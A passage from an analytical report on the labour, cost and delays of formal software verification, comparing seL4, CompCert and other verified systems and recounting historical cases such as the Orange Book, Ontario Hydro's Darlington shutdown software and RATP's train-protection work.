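EverCrypt has no labour figure because it builds on code and proofs from earlier libraries. The two Rust systems, both verified with Verus, come from a comparison that withheld their names. *Applying Modern Verification Techniques to a Root-of-Trust Bootloader* (Gordon and Weinhold, 2025) describes using Verus to specify a key security property of an existing bootloader, the program that starts a device. The bootloader's developers had not planned for verification.

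### Did better automation lower the cost?

Total labour per line fell a long way after seL4. The later functional-correctness projects in the table needed 0.4 to 0.7 person-years per 1,000 lines, against 1.6 for seL4 even excluding work on its tools. Automation doesn't seem to explain the whole difference. Ironclad Apps and IronFleet both relied on Dafny's automation, but CompCert needed only 0.5 in the same year as seL4, with what Leroy described as low proof automation. CertiKOS, also in Coq, needed 0.6.

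The kind of system seems to matter at least as much. CompCert translates programs in separate passes, each producing a slightly simpler language. The team could prove each pass on its own, usually in 1,500 to 3,000 lines, and then chain the results together. The CertiKOS developers divided their kernel into layers for the same reason, and they used a modified CompCert to carry their results down to assembly code. In seL4, by contrast, almost every part depends on the others. Lines of code are also hard to compare across languages. Leroy estimated that the 15,000 lines of compiler code in the 2018 version of CompCert would be equivalent to about 60,000 lines of Java.

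A comparison within one research group removes some of these differences. In *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a post on the blog microkerneldude, Gernot Heiser, a co-author of both seL4 papers, describes a file system called BilbyFS. The team wrote it in Cogent, a language whose compiler produces C code and a proof that the C matches the source, so people only have to prove that the source meets the specification. BilbyFS took 0.6 person-years per 1,000 lines, nearly 60% less than the 1.4 for seL4 on the same basis.

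That result covers only two operations, totaling 500 lines of code. A file system is also easier to divide than a microkernel, and Heiser warned that effort grows roughly with the square of size. So automation probably helped, but the fall would be smaller on a larger or more interdependent system. The published accounts can't show whether the effort ratio fell, because so few of them give the time spent on the code alone.

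BilbyFS also shows that proof size can be a poor measure of labour. The larger of the two operations needed 5,700 lines of proof for 300 lines of code, or 19 to 1. seL4 had the same ratio of hand-written proof to code, but BilbyFS took less than half as much labour per line of code.

### Heiser's objection to proof-to-code ratios

In *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), Heiser calls the proof-to-code ratio "a meaningless metric". He was criticizing a table in a peer-reviewed paper that listed seL4 at 20 lines of proof per line of code and newer systems at 5 to 15. Readers would naturally take the lower ratios as a large gain in efficiency.

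Heiser's main reason is that such a ratio ignores how much the proof establishes. Take a function that sorts a list of numbers. One could prove only that it returns a list of the right length in increasing order, but a function that always returned 0, 1, 2 and so on would pass. One could also prove that every number in the result occurs in the input, but the function could still turn 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. A complete specification must require each number to appear equally often in both lists. The code is the same in all three cases but the proof gets longer each time, so the weakest proof has the best ratio.

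Code size can also vary while the specification stays the same. Sorting algorithms, for example, vary in length but all meet the same complete specification. A verbose program could have a lower ratio simply because it has more lines in the denominator.

Heiser also argues that the ratio of proof to specification is a fair basis for comparison only if the two grow in proportion. In seL4, proof size has grown roughly as the square of the size of the statement. Where that holds, a specification twice as long needs four times as much proof, so the ratio doubles with no loss of efficiency and small systems look better than large ones.

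The next table uses Heiser's figures, in thousands of lines. SeKVM is a verified version of KVM, a Linux hypervisor (a program that runs several operating systems on one machine). The last column divides lines of proof by the square of lines of specification. If the square law held exactly and every team were equally efficient, this ratio would be the same for all six.

| System | Method | Code | Specification | Proof | Proof ÷ code | Proof ÷ specification² |
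|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | Proof assistant | 8.5 | 4.9 | 165 | 19 | 7 |
| CertiKOS | Proof assistant | 6.5 | 1.4 | 95 | 15 | 48 |
| SeKVM | Proof assistant | 3.8 | 1.7 | 24 | 6 | 8 |
| Ironclad Apps | Automated verifier | 7.0 | 3.5 | 33 | 5 | 3 |
| Rust system A | Automated verifier | 0.5 | 0.6 | 5 | 10 | 14 |
| Rust system B | Automated verifier | 4.6 | 2.3 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

seL4 has the worst ratio of proof to code but does slightly better than SeKVM in the last column. Two of the three automated systems do better still. Heiser suspects that system A is an exception because it is so small that fixed overheads dominate. Reading trend lines off a graph of the same data, Heiser puts the advantage of automated tools at about a factor of five, while declining to treat the lines as predictions.

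The last column isn't reliable either. CertiKOS has 5,249 lines of specifications for individual kernel functions, but Heiser's table lists 1,400, presumably because it counts only the top level. Using the larger number would cut CertiKOS's score from 48 to about 3. The square law is also based on work with proof assistants, and nobody has shown that it holds for automated verifiers. Because the table covers only six systems and the scores depend so heavily on which lines are counted, it can't reliably rank teams or tools.

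If the square law holds, dividing a system into k equal, independent modules should cut the total size of the proof by a factor of k. Each module has 1/k of the specification and so needs 1/k² of the proof, and there are k modules. In practice, the saving would be smaller, because the modules' specifications add up to more than the original and someone has to prove that the modules work together. Heiser doubts that dividing seL4 this way would help, describing a microkernel as the "black gunk" left after the easy parts have been removed.

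Heiser therefore did not expect systems like seL4 to become much cheaper to verify soon. AI has since put that forecast in doubt. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes a proof of the xv6 teaching kernel. The proof was written with AI agents in 102 days and has about 240 lines for every line of code. By the usual ratio of proof to code, it would be by far the least efficient proof discussed here.

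### Cost per line against conventional assurance

Supporters of formal verification often claim that it costs less than established ways of gaining high assurance. Their usual comparison is with Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products at levels from EAL1 to EAL7. A rule of thumb in the industry puts EAL6 at $1,000 per line of code, or about $8.7 million for seL4. (The 2009 seL4 paper gives $10,000 per line and $87 million. Klein and colleagues later called this an "embarrassing typo".)

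In 2014, Klein and colleagues reported that seL4 cost $362 per line, including the kernel, the proof and the tools. They estimated that a new kernel built and proved in the same way would cost $127 per line. Klein's earlier paper gives $700 per line for all 25 person-years of verification and a little under $350 for the 12 spent on the kernel itself. The $700 and $362 figures cover nearly the same amount of labour, so the two calculations must price it differently. On 8,700 lines of code, they imply about $244,000 and $139,000 per person-year, respectively. At the higher rate, the $362 figure would rise to about $640, which is still below $1,000 but by a much smaller margin.

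*Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues, 2014), a white paper by NICTA researchers and staff of the defence company General Dynamics, gives a range of $200 to $400 per line. The range is based only on seL4. The white paper cites the $362, plus $78 for later security proofs, and estimates that a similar effort would now cost half as much, or around $200. General Dynamics was selling a related kernel and planned to sell seL4 too, so it had an interest in declaring affordability "no longer a barrier".

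The white paper also describes $200 as comparable to the cost of similar low-assurance software, but the seL4 figures don't support that. At the 2014 article's labour rate, the 4 person-years that SLOCCount estimates for an ordinary kernel would come to about $64 per line. Heiser's comparison with Pistachio is more careful. He puts the cost of seL4, excluding its tools, at two to three times that of Pistachio, and notes that Pistachio's figure excludes the cost of finding bugs later.

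The comparison with EAL6 also has problems, and Klein concedes that it is "not entirely fair". Common Criteria mostly concerns security properties, not functional correctness. Certification also requires work beyond verification, such as independent evaluation and paperwork, which the $362 does not cover. Klein replies that functional correctness is at least as hard to prove as a particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. Both points are reasonable, but neither establishes what a certified seL4 would cost.

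The $1,000 rule of thumb is weak evidence. Heiser attributes a similar figure to Green Hills, which makes a rival high-assurance kernel, and says that figure covered everything from design to certification. The two figures may well have the same origin. Either way, the comparison is between one research project and one industry estimate.

Certification can still be expensive when a proof already exists. In March 2026, CompCert helped to earn certification credit for critical avionics software on a computer for ATR 42 and 72 aircraft. This was the first time that using a compiler had helped to earn such credit. The proof made the credit possible, but the CompCert website calls the qualification "a huge effort", even though the compiler's main proof had existed for well over a decade.

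Judging by the seL4 figures, if a small, critical program needs very high assurance anyway, proving it correct probably costs no more than the technical work that certification would otherwise require. The proof also gives stronger evidence about the code. The figures don't show that proof costs less than certification as a whole.

Klein also describes a way to spread the cost of proof over a larger system. In one example, a user at one terminal can connect to either of two secret networks, and no information may pass between them. Each connection runs through its own copy of Linux, with around a million lines of code that nobody has to trust. The kernel keeps the copies apart, and a manager program of about 2,000 lines wipes everything when the user switches. At $362 per line, proving the manager and the kernel would cost about $3.9 million, or less than $4 per line of the whole system.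 The proof would cover the flow of information between the networks, but not whether anything else in Linux worked.

### Projects that did not finish

Nearly every system in these tables has a completed proof, but Klein and colleagues mention several projects without one in their history of kernel verification. In the late 1970s a group at UCLA spent 5 person-years on a secure version of Unix and completed 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs. PSOS, from the same period, never got far with proofs about its code. Two later projects, VFiasco and Robin, produced a precise model of much of C++ but did not verify a substantial part of a kernel. Verisoft, a German project that aimed to verify everything from the processor up to the applications, left some of its proofs incomplete.

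Its successor, Verisoft XT, tried to verify Hyper-V, Microsoft's commercial hypervisor. In an earlier paper, Klein cited the project as evidence that the technology could handle tens of thousands of lines of concurrent C. By 2014, Klein and colleagues were reporting that the project had abandoned the proof of functional correctness and had instead demonstrated some of the techniques on a small, idealised "baby hypervisor".

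Counting abandoned projects could considerably raise the estimated effort per proof. If one team gives up after 5 person-years for every team that finishes after 10, the field spends 15 person-years on each completed proof, 50% more than the published figure. Nobody has collected the data to calculate the real adjustment. The failures of the 1970s should probably get little weight, because computer support for proof was rudimentary then.

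Verisoft XT is more worrying, since it had modern tools and a large industrial partner. It probably struggled partly because Hyper-V was already a product, whereas Leroy's team wrote CompCert from scratch along with its proof. The seL4 team made about 200 changes to its detailed design during the first stage of the proof, roughly half to fix bugs and the rest to make proving easier. Klein and colleagues say that this freedom to rearrange the code was essential to finishing in the available time. So where people have to write the proofs, a team that takes on finished code it can't change should expect to need more effort than these published figures suggest.

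## How proofs grow and how far they trail new code in seL4

The labour figures for seL4 describe one proof of one version of the kernel, finished in 2009. The kernel has since grown from about 9,300 lines to between 10,000 and 12,000, according to Heiser's article *seL4* (March 2026). Andronick reported in *The seL4 Verification Journey* (2022) that the proofs had grown from 200,000 lines to more than a million. Much of that growth came from proving security properties and from repeating proofs for other processor types. The resulting archive shows how proof effort grows with the size of what people try to prove, and how long new code goes without a proof.

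### How effort grows with size

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) used size and effort data from the history of nine projects connected with the seL4 proof. Effort in person-weeks rose roughly linearly with lines of proof, both for whole projects and for individual people. According to *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), a review of the team's research, a linear fit accounted for 91% of the variation in effort across whole projects (R² = 0.91) and 93% across 24 individual contributions (R² = 0.93). Within this team, lines of proof were therefore a good guide to effort, and a large proof took about as much work per line as a small one.

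The square law that Heiser used to compare kernels comes from a 2015 study by Matichuk, Murray and colleagues, *Empirical Study Towards a Leading Indicator for Cost of Formal Software Verification*. They analysed 15,018 lemmas (the intermediate results that make up a large proof) from six projects, totalling over 215,000 lines of proof. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof, and the other two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library of Isabelle proofs.

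In this study, the size of a statement is the number of distinct definitions needed to state it, including the definitions those definitions depend on. The size of a proof is its number of lines plus the lines of every lemma from the same project that it relies on. A 3-line proof that uses an 11-line lemma counts as 14 lines. Counting only the proof's own lines could make a major theorem look trivial because its last step was short.

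On these measures, proof size grew roughly as the square of statement size, but the fit was poor for some projects because they contained statements that mention large definitions unnecessarily. For example, stating that "the kernel is in a valid state or it is not" requires the full definition of a valid state, which may depend on hundreds of other definitions, but the statement is true whatever "valid" means. The researchers therefore recalculated each statement's size without the definitions that its proof never used. *Automation for Proof Engineering* (Matichuk, 2018) gives both sets of results.

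| Project | Lemmas | R², all definitions counted | R², unused definitions removed | Coefficient of the squared term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4: invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.043 |
| seL4: design matches specification | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.017 |
| seL4: integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.006 |
| seL4: confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.008 |
| Model of a Java dialect | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
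| Solver for logical formulas | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.1 |

The correction greatly improves the fit for confidentiality, but it requires a finished proof, so a manager can't use it to forecast the size of a new one. Klein and colleagues reply that an experienced engineer could discard obviously irrelevant definitions in advance, but nobody has tested how well that works.

A plausible explanation for the square law is that in a kernel where most parts share data, every operation has to preserve every invariant. Ten operations and ten invariants give 100 combinations to prove, while 20 of each give 400.

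The fitted curve for the seL4 invariants predicts 0.04325s² − 4.4s + 100 lines of proof for a statement of size s. A statement of size 400 therefore needs about 5,260 lines, and one of size 800 needs about 24,260, or 4.6 times as many. If the larger statement splits into two independent halves, the total is about 10,520 lines, plus whatever it takes to prove that the halves work together. Each further independent part of size 400 adds about 5,260 lines, so the proof grows linearly, apart from the work of proving that the parts fit together.

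Effort rises linearly with lines of proof, so it should follow the same pattern. The team also found that, across the kernel's operations, the length of the specification closely tracked the length of the C code. Together, these results suggest that the labour of proving an interdependent system should grow with the square of its code size. If the labour of writing the code grows only in proportion to its size, the ratio of proof effort to coding effort doubles when the code size doubles. A kernel twice as large as seL4 would have a ratio of about 10, compared with seL4's 5.2.

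That would support the claim that assurance falls further behind as systems grow, at least where their parts are hard to separate. But the calculation combines three studies that measured different things. Klein and colleagues acknowledge nobody has shown that the number of definitions in a lemma tracks the length of a specification. They present the result as an indication and leave a predictive model as an open question.

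### Whether the square law applies elsewhere

The 15,018 lemmas provide less evidence than 15,018 independent measurements would, because each lemma's proof size includes the lemmas it relies on, so the same lines count many times. A good quadratic fit also doesn't prove that the true exponent is 2, since a somewhat different curve might fit almost as well.

The coefficients vary too much to carry over from one project to another. Even within seL4, the largest is about seven times the smallest. The solver's coefficient is nearly 100 times that of the seL4 invariants, so a statement about the solver would need a much longer proof than an seL4 invariant of the same size.

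In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues ran the same analysis on all 215 entries in the archive as of April 2015. About 50 had an R² above 0.7, another 50 were between 0.5 and 0.7, and the rest, about half, had a lower R² or too few lemmas to fit a curve. The best-fitting entries were mainly about software verification, which suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to seL4. But even among those entries the coefficients ranged from 0.07 to 21.29, and Blanchette and colleagues concluded that statement size alone can't predict proof size.

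For example, one entry formalises a family of languages for describing concurrent processes, and nearly every lemma mentions the definition of the language. That definition is so large that most of the lemma statements are almost the same size, although some of their proofs are much longer than others.

seL4 may also be a bad guide to ordinary software because it is unusually hard to divide into modules. LionsOS, an operating system that Heiser's group is building on top of seL4, is much more modular. Most of its components have fewer than 500 lines of code, and the kernel keeps them apart, so people can verify each one separately. According to Heiser's 2026 article, early trials suggest that automated verifiers can handle components of this kind, and the group expects to finish the verification in 2027. If it does, LionsOS will be a useful test of whether dividing a system really does keep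 the growth of its proof close to linear.

### How long new features waited for a proof

The archive's dates give a rough measure of verification delay. Sillitoe (2026), in *Resurrecting seL4's WCET Analysis*, gives the year of each major proof, and the project's announcements add detail. First-use dates are harder to establish. The 2017 review says the kernel was already available on 64-bit Intel, 64-bit Arm and RISC-V processors, and mentions real-time scheduling as a recent addition. Those features were first used by 2017 at the latest, so the true delays may be longer than those in the table.

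Integrity here means that no program can change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that no program can read or infer it without authorisation. The last column gives the difference in calendar years, and a dash means that the project has reported no completed proof.

| Feature | Available to users | Functional correctness | Integrity | Confidentiality | Years from use to correctness proof |
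|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | Open source in 2014 | 2009 | 2011 | 2013 | None |
| 64-bit Intel | By 2017 | 2018 | – | – | At least 1 |
| 64-bit RISC-V | By 2017 | June 2020 | Mid-2021 | Probably late 2021 | At least 3 |
| 64-bit Arm | By 2017 | 2024 | By March 2026 | Mid to late 2026 | At least 7 |
| Mixed-criticality scheduler | By 2017 | 2026, on RISC-V | – | – | At least 9 |
| Several processor cores | Date unclear | Due in late 2028 | – | – | Still open |
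| Time protection | Research prototype by 2019 | – | – | Proof in progress | Not in general use |

The team finished the correctness proof for the original 32-bit kernel five years before releasing the code as open source, and the confidentiality proof one year before. Every later feature in the table with a known date of general use reached users before its proof was complete. The same team, using the same methods, therefore had no delay in one case and a nine-year delay in another. The difference arose because the kernel had users by the time of the later features, and they could run new code without waiting for a proof.

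The delays for the three 64-bit processors were one, three and seven years, and they increased mostly because the developers verified the three versions in turn. All three versions were available by 2017, and the developers completed their correctness proofs in 2018, 2020 and 2024.

About five years of the seven-year lag for 64-bit Arm passed before serious work began on the proofs, and the correctness proof itself took about two. Andronick described the proofs as "now starting" in 2022, and the team finished the correctness proof in 2024. Low demand does not explain the delay, since 64-bit Arm is widely used.

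Repeating the security proofs seems to have become quicker. Confidentiality was proved four years after functional correctness on 32-bit Arm, probably under two years after it on RISC-V, and about two years after it on 64-bit Arm. Heiser's *RISC-V (RV64) is the third ISA with verified seL4* dates the RISC-V correctness proof to June 2020. Heiser's *seL4 integrity enforcement proved for RISC-V* (2021) reported the integrity proof in August 2021, when confidentiality was still in progress, and *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* followed. Reuse of the earlier work probably explains much of the improvement, though staffing may have differed too.

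### What the developers finished for the new scheduler

The mixed-criticality scheduler (MCS) lets urgent and less urgent tasks share a processor safely. In Heiser's example, a control loop runs every 100 milliseconds and needs 20 milliseconds of processing. If the loop had top priority, it could block the network driver long enough to lose data. With MCS, the driver can interrupt the loop, but only for a fixed share of the time, such as 2 microseconds in every 10.

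Published accounts of its proof appear to conflict. In March 2026, the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* gave the third quarter of 2027 as the expected completion date for the proof of the C code. Heiser's article from the same month described the scheduler as unverified and also gave 2027. Then the Foundation's *seL4 News* announced that Proofcraft, a company founded by former leaders of the university verification team, had finished the functional correctness proof on RISC-V. The announcement is undated, but it appears between the release of seL4 15.0.0 on 31 March (Lyons, McLeod and colleagues, 2026, *seL4 15.0.0*) and an item about an anniversary on 29 July.

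Functional correctness covers the C code, so the announcement implies that the C proof for RISC-V was finished at least a year before the roadmap's date. The roadmap doesn't name a processor, so its 2027 date may include the 64-bit Arm version, which Proofcraft was due to begin next. Sillitoe's timeline, from July 2026, also places the MCS proof in 2026.

The announcement mentions no proofs of integrity or confidentiality for MCS, and no proof that the compiled binary matches the C code. MCS on 64-bit Arm still has no completed correctness proof.

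### How many configurations have a proof

Kolanski, Andronick and Klein (2022) joked in *seL4 verification roadmap* that customers usually want the combination of processor and features that the developers don't have. Three processor families, two word lengths, two schedulers and a choice of one core or several give 24 combinations, before counting support for virtual machines.

McInerney (2024) reported in *seL4 verification* that 18 of 32 configurations (56%) were verified. Proofcraft aimed to raise that share to between 90% and 100% and to automate the work for new configurations. The March 2026 roadmap gives no new count but lists verification support as available for all Arm platforms. The share has therefore probably risen, though the size of the increase is unknown. The share counts every configuration equally, so it doesn't measure what proportion of devices run a verified version.

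seL4 version 17.0.0, released later in 2026, fixed security-relevant problems in unverified configurations and in code that the proofs don't cover. The AI company Anthropic had reported several of them.

Even a verified configuration can lack a proof that its users would expect. In *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, Sison explains that nobody had proved that the formal specification matches the seL4 reference manual's English descriptions of what each request to the kernel should do. Anyone verifying a program that runs on seL4 needs such a proof.

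Some requests make this difficult. A program that asks to receive a signal may have to wait for another program to send one, and the kernel may handle any number of unrelated requests in the meantime. A proof has to cover the first request, the signal and every possible sequence of events between them. Sison reports that proofs for some of these cases are almost complete, about 17 years after the original correctness proof.

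### Why the proofs came late

The developers mention money more than anything else. In 2022, Kolanski and colleagues had funding to prove invariants for 64-bit Arm, but not for the two large proofs that connect the specification to the C code. They could start the C proof for MCS but not finish it. A donation from the company XCalibyte later paid for a framework covering about 500 C functions. In *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, the seL4 Foundation then asked for more money to finish the proof.

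The order of events supports the developers' claim that a lack of funding delayed the proofs. RISC-V had a corporate sponsor, HENSOLDT Cyber, and got its correctness proof four years before 64-bit Arm. The Arm proof advanced once the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supported it. However, the developers sell verification, so they have an interest in blaming funding, and the 2022 talk ended by inviting potential sponsors to get in touch.

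Funding explains less of the delay for MCS. Heiser said in the comments on his *seL4 on RISC-V verified to binary code* (2021) that work on the MCS proof was already under way, though not fully funded. The proof took at least five more years. McInerney explains that the scheduler was hard to verify because it added about 15% more code, introduced new kinds of kernel object, made many existing functions much longer and affected invariants that the team had already proved. If the square law held exactly, 15% more code would mean about 32% more proof, since 1.15² is about 1.32.

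One loop in the scheduler shows how a small piece of code can create work throughout the kernel. The kernel stores a task's time budget in portions, and the first portion must last at least twice as long as the kernel's slowest operation. If it is too short, the kernel merges it with the next portion and repeats until it is long enough. For example, if the minimum is 10 microseconds and the portions are 3, 4 and 6, merging the first two gives only 7, so the kernel adds the third to get 13 and the loop stops.

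If the task's total budget were only 8 microseconds, the loop would run out of portions. To prove that the loop always ends properly, the team had to show that every budget is at least 10 microseconds. This became a new system-wide invariant, which the rest of the kernel must also preserve. The team also had to rule out arithmetic overflow when the kernel adds portions. Because the specification describes the portions as a list while the C code keeps them in a circular array, the proof had to show that the two always correspond.

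The experience with MCS counts against Maurer's 1979 prediction that repairing a proof would take only slightly more work than changing the program. The prediction may hold for self-contained subroutines, but MCS changed data and rules that much of the kernel relies on. Earlier additions that affected less of the kernel, such as a faster way to choose the next task, did not need a separate line of development.

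The main obstacle for time protection, which aims to stop programs from leaking secrets through timing, has been hardware. A malicious program that knows a secret can fill parts of a processor's cache in a pattern, which another program can work out from how long its own memory accesses take. To prevent this, the kernel has to divide up or clear everything in the processor that one program might affect and another might notice.

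Researchers had built and tested such a defence for seL4 by 2019, but they found that Intel and Arm processors lacked some of the instructions it needed. They could sometimes clear a cache indirectly by filling it with other data. But to prove that this works, they would need an exact model of how the cache chooses what to replace, which manufacturers would be reluctant to provide. More proof engineers alone could not have solved this problem. Sison reports that a research RISC-V processor now has the missing features.

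### Keeping finished proofs valid

Every change to verified code can invalidate part of its proof. Kolanski and colleagues point out that any optimisation to the kernel requires proof updates for every verified configuration. Each newly verified configuration therefore adds work to later changes. If a change needs a week of proof repair on each of four configurations, and none of the repair carries over, the repair takes four weeks in total. A fifth configuration would add another week.

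MCS added a second problem because the team developed its proof on a separate branch, where they could not easily use improvements to the main proof without duplicating work. The developers plan to merge the branches by making MCS the default once the existing proofs cover it. They are also separating the reasoning that applies to every processor from the parts specific to each, so that they can maintain the shared part once. By 2024 they had done this for the invariants of the abstract specification and were working on the proofs that connect that specification to the code.

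Klein and colleagues deliberately limited their statistical work to the initial development of proofs, which leaves out maintenance. Published effort ratios for seL4 therefore understate the effort needed to keep a changing kernel verified over its lifetime, and nobody has measured by how much.

Assurance can also disappear without maintenance. In November 2011, researchers completed an analysis that put a safe upper limit on how long any kernel operation could take. According to Sillitoe, it had become unusable by about 2017. Trustworthy Systems' *Guaranteeing timeliness of MCS on seL4* explains that Arm stopped publishing the instruction timings the analysis needed, and the program behind it lost its maintainers. MCS also made the kernel more complex, so the team could not simply repeat the old work. They restored the analysis in 2026, but only for RISC-V. Users of newer Arm processors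 still lack the limit on kernel delays that seL4 could offer on older ones in 2011.

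## What happened when approval had to come before use

Users of seL4 could run new features years before anyone finished the proofs, because nothing required them to wait. In some fields, a regulator or buyer requires evidence before release, so slow checking delays it. Builders and buyers handled these delays very differently in American military computing, at a Canadian nuclear station, on the Paris Métro and in the aircraft industry.

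### The Orange Book

In August 1983 the US Department of Defense published criteria for rating the security of commercial computer systems, known as the Orange Book. The ratings ran from D, for minimal protection, up through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1. The higher classes were for computers shared by people with different security clearances, where no one should be able to read material above their own clearance.

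To earn an A1 rating, a developer had to write a formal specification of the system's design and use a government-approved tool to show that the specification agreed with a mathematical model of the security policy. The developer did not have to prove that the code matched the design. In *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, Lipner (2015) explains that earlier drafts included a higher class, A2, which would have required verification down to the source code. The published book reduced A2 to speculation about what might lie beyond A1.

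The tools of the time explain the retreat. On one early project, specialists verified two to six lines of code per working day, and fewer than 200 people had the skills to do it. At that rate, a kernel of 10,000 lines would have taken 8 to 23 person-years.

Even proof of the design alone was rare. Lipner's yearly figures for 1984 to 1998 add up as follows.

| Class | Completed evaluations |
|---|---|
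| C1 | 1 |
| C2 | 32 |
| B1 | 28 |
| B2 | 6 |
| B3 | 5 |
| A1 | 4 |

Only 4 of 76 evaluations ended in an A1 rating, and the totals count some products more than once because vendors submitted several versions. An encyclopedia article, *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, gives Honeywell's SCOMP, Aesec's GEMSOS and Boeing's SNS Server as examples of A1 systems. SCOMP was the first, in 1985. Its developers found the approved tools slow and had to do much of the analysis by hand.

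Evaluations could take years. Work on Blacker, a set of devices for securing the US Defense Data Network, began in 1984, and Blacker received its A1 rating in 1991 after five years of evaluation. Evaluations were slow partly because evaluators and vendors interpreted the criteria differently. According to Lipner, evaluators demanded design documents even for the lower rating classes, and vendors hired people to write documents that satisfied the evaluators but did not guide the programmers. Lipner had worked for a vendor, so this is the vendors' side of the argument.

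### Why Digital cancelled its security kernel

That vendor was Digital Equipment Corporation, then a major computer maker. It conceived a security kernel for its VAX computers in 1981 and had a research prototype running by 1984, but full field tests with outside users did not begin until late 1989. The kernel had almost 50,000 executable statements. Its formal specification would have run to more than 12,000 lines, but the team never completed it. The field tests went well and the developers were confident of an A1 rating, but Digital cancelled the product in 1990.

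Lipner, the manager responsible, decided that too few customers would buy the kernel. The VAX models it ran on had become slow and expensive compared with newer ones. The team had left out Ethernet support to save time, and potential users complained. Many customers had moved from large shared computers to workstations, which had less need for a kernel that kept users apart. US export controls would also have hindered sales, even to NATO allies.

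It is hard to say how much of the nine years was due to proof. The developers also had to turn a prototype into a product, and they reached field testing without finishing the formal specification. But any delay was damaging in a market that moved this fast.

Other vendors had similar trouble. Honeywell sold fewer than 30 copies of the original SCOMP and never broke even. When the company planned a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, so Honeywell dropped the formal work. Government buyers would require strong security in a call for bids and later waive it. By 1987 official policy for systems handling national security information required only class C2, under the slogan "C2 by '92".

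In practice, the Orange Book never made approval a condition of use. Buyers who didn't want to wait for an A1 system could choose a newer, cheaper one with a lower rating, and most did. The vendors who had paid for the slow checking bore the losses, and there was still a gap between the systems in use and those that had been formally verified.

### Darlington's shutdown software

The Darlington nuclear station, east of Toronto, has four reactors, each with two independent emergency shutdown systems (Craigen, Gerhart and Ralston, 1994). One system drops neutron-absorbing rods into the core, and the other injects a neutron-absorbing liquid into the moderator, the fluid that slows neutrons down. In 1982 the owner, Ontario Hydro, chose to have software determine when to shut down a reactor, which was a first for Canada.

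Kelly, who took part, describes what followed in *Parnas Tables*. Ontario Hydro had already written about 7,000 lines of FORTRAN and 13,000 lines of Pascal and tested them extensively when the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, raised concerns about the software's quality in 1987. Many design documents did not exist. The regulator judged a first attempt at verification inadequate and brought in the computer scientist David Parnas as an adviser.

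Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum (2011), in *Software Certification Experience in the Canadian Nuclear Industry*, set out the procedure that Parnas proposed.

1. Ontario Hydro and the reactor's manufacturer wrote a precise description of what each shutdown system had to do, in the form of mathematical tables.
2. A team of analysts worked through the code and made a table for every subprogram, giving its outputs directly in terms of its inputs.
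3. A separate team compared the two sets of tables and investigated every mathematical difference to see whether it changed the system's behaviour.
4. The companies then took the regulator through the results in a meeting with an independent moderator.

For example, suppose a subprogram subtracts 5 from a sensor reading, stores the result and triggers a shutdown if the result exceeds 100. Its table leaves out the stored value and lists a shutdown for readings above 105. If the requirements table specifies a shutdown at 105 or above, the two tables differ at exactly 105, and an engineer has to decide whether the difference is dangerous.

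People did almost all of this by hand. No computer checked the comparison, so it was not formal verification in the strict sense. One sample subprogram with 34 executable lines produced about 21 pages of tables. The full set filled 24 two-inch binders. Kelly recalls working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, along with many colleagues.

Kelly estimates the labour cost as 60 × 60 × 52 × 100, apparently meaning 60 people working 60-hour weeks for a year at $100 an hour. That gives $18.7 million, or more than $900 per line of code. The hours amount to about 100 person-years at a normal working week, which is roughly twice the labour per line of the seL4 proof, even including the work on seL4's tools.

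The idle station could easily have cost more than the labour. Kelly estimated that interest on the money borrowed to build it was $1.8 million a day, so the labour bill equalled about ten days' interest. The interest figure covers all four reactors. If the review delayed only one, its share of the interest would have exceeded the labour bill after about six weeks, not counting lost electricity sales. Wassyng and colleagues call the delay "extremely costly", but neither they nor Kelly says how many days it lasted.

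When a finished plant is waiting for approval, how long the checking takes can matter more than the effort ratio. The owner should be willing to pay for a much more laborious method if it finishes sooner.

The regulator granted a licence in 1990, but with conditions. Ontario Hydro could not change the software, because the regulator would have struggled to judge the safety of any change without repeating the entire verification. The company also had to redesign the software within a set number of years to make it easier to maintain.

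Kelly thinks the exercise was poor value because it cost more than $30 million and brought "no increase in safety". But he mentions in his slides, without explanation, a coding error that did affect safety, which makes this claim hard to assess. He also objects that the exercise ignored the compiler and the program's timing. Wassyng and colleagues, who helped develop the replacement method, mainly blame the order of work. They conclude that verification after development "is much more difficult than it needs to be".

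For the redesign, engineers wrote the requirements as tables from the start, in a form that nuclear engineers could read. They checked the design against the requirements and then the code against the design, so each comparison was smaller than the one in the original project. They also specified constants as ranges, so if a limit could lie anywhere between 90 and 110, for instance, changing it from 100 to 105 needed no new verification. The regulator audited one slice of the finished system instead of re-examining everything, and the developers couldn't know in advance which slice it would be. Lawford and Wassyng complain that critics still cite the cost of the original project to dismiss tabular methods.

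### Paris Métro line 14

RATP, the public transport operator in Paris, had also begun by checking finished code. *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (Bonvoisin, 2017) describes SACEM, a computerised train-protection system for the suburban line RER A. Its development started in 1977, and it had more than 60,000 lines of code. Before it entered service, safety concerns led RATP to have the code modelled in Z, a mathematical notation, with help from Jean-Raymond Abrial. Although checking finished code is hard, the work uncovered about 20 unsafe scenarios, which the developers corrected before passengers used the system in 1989.

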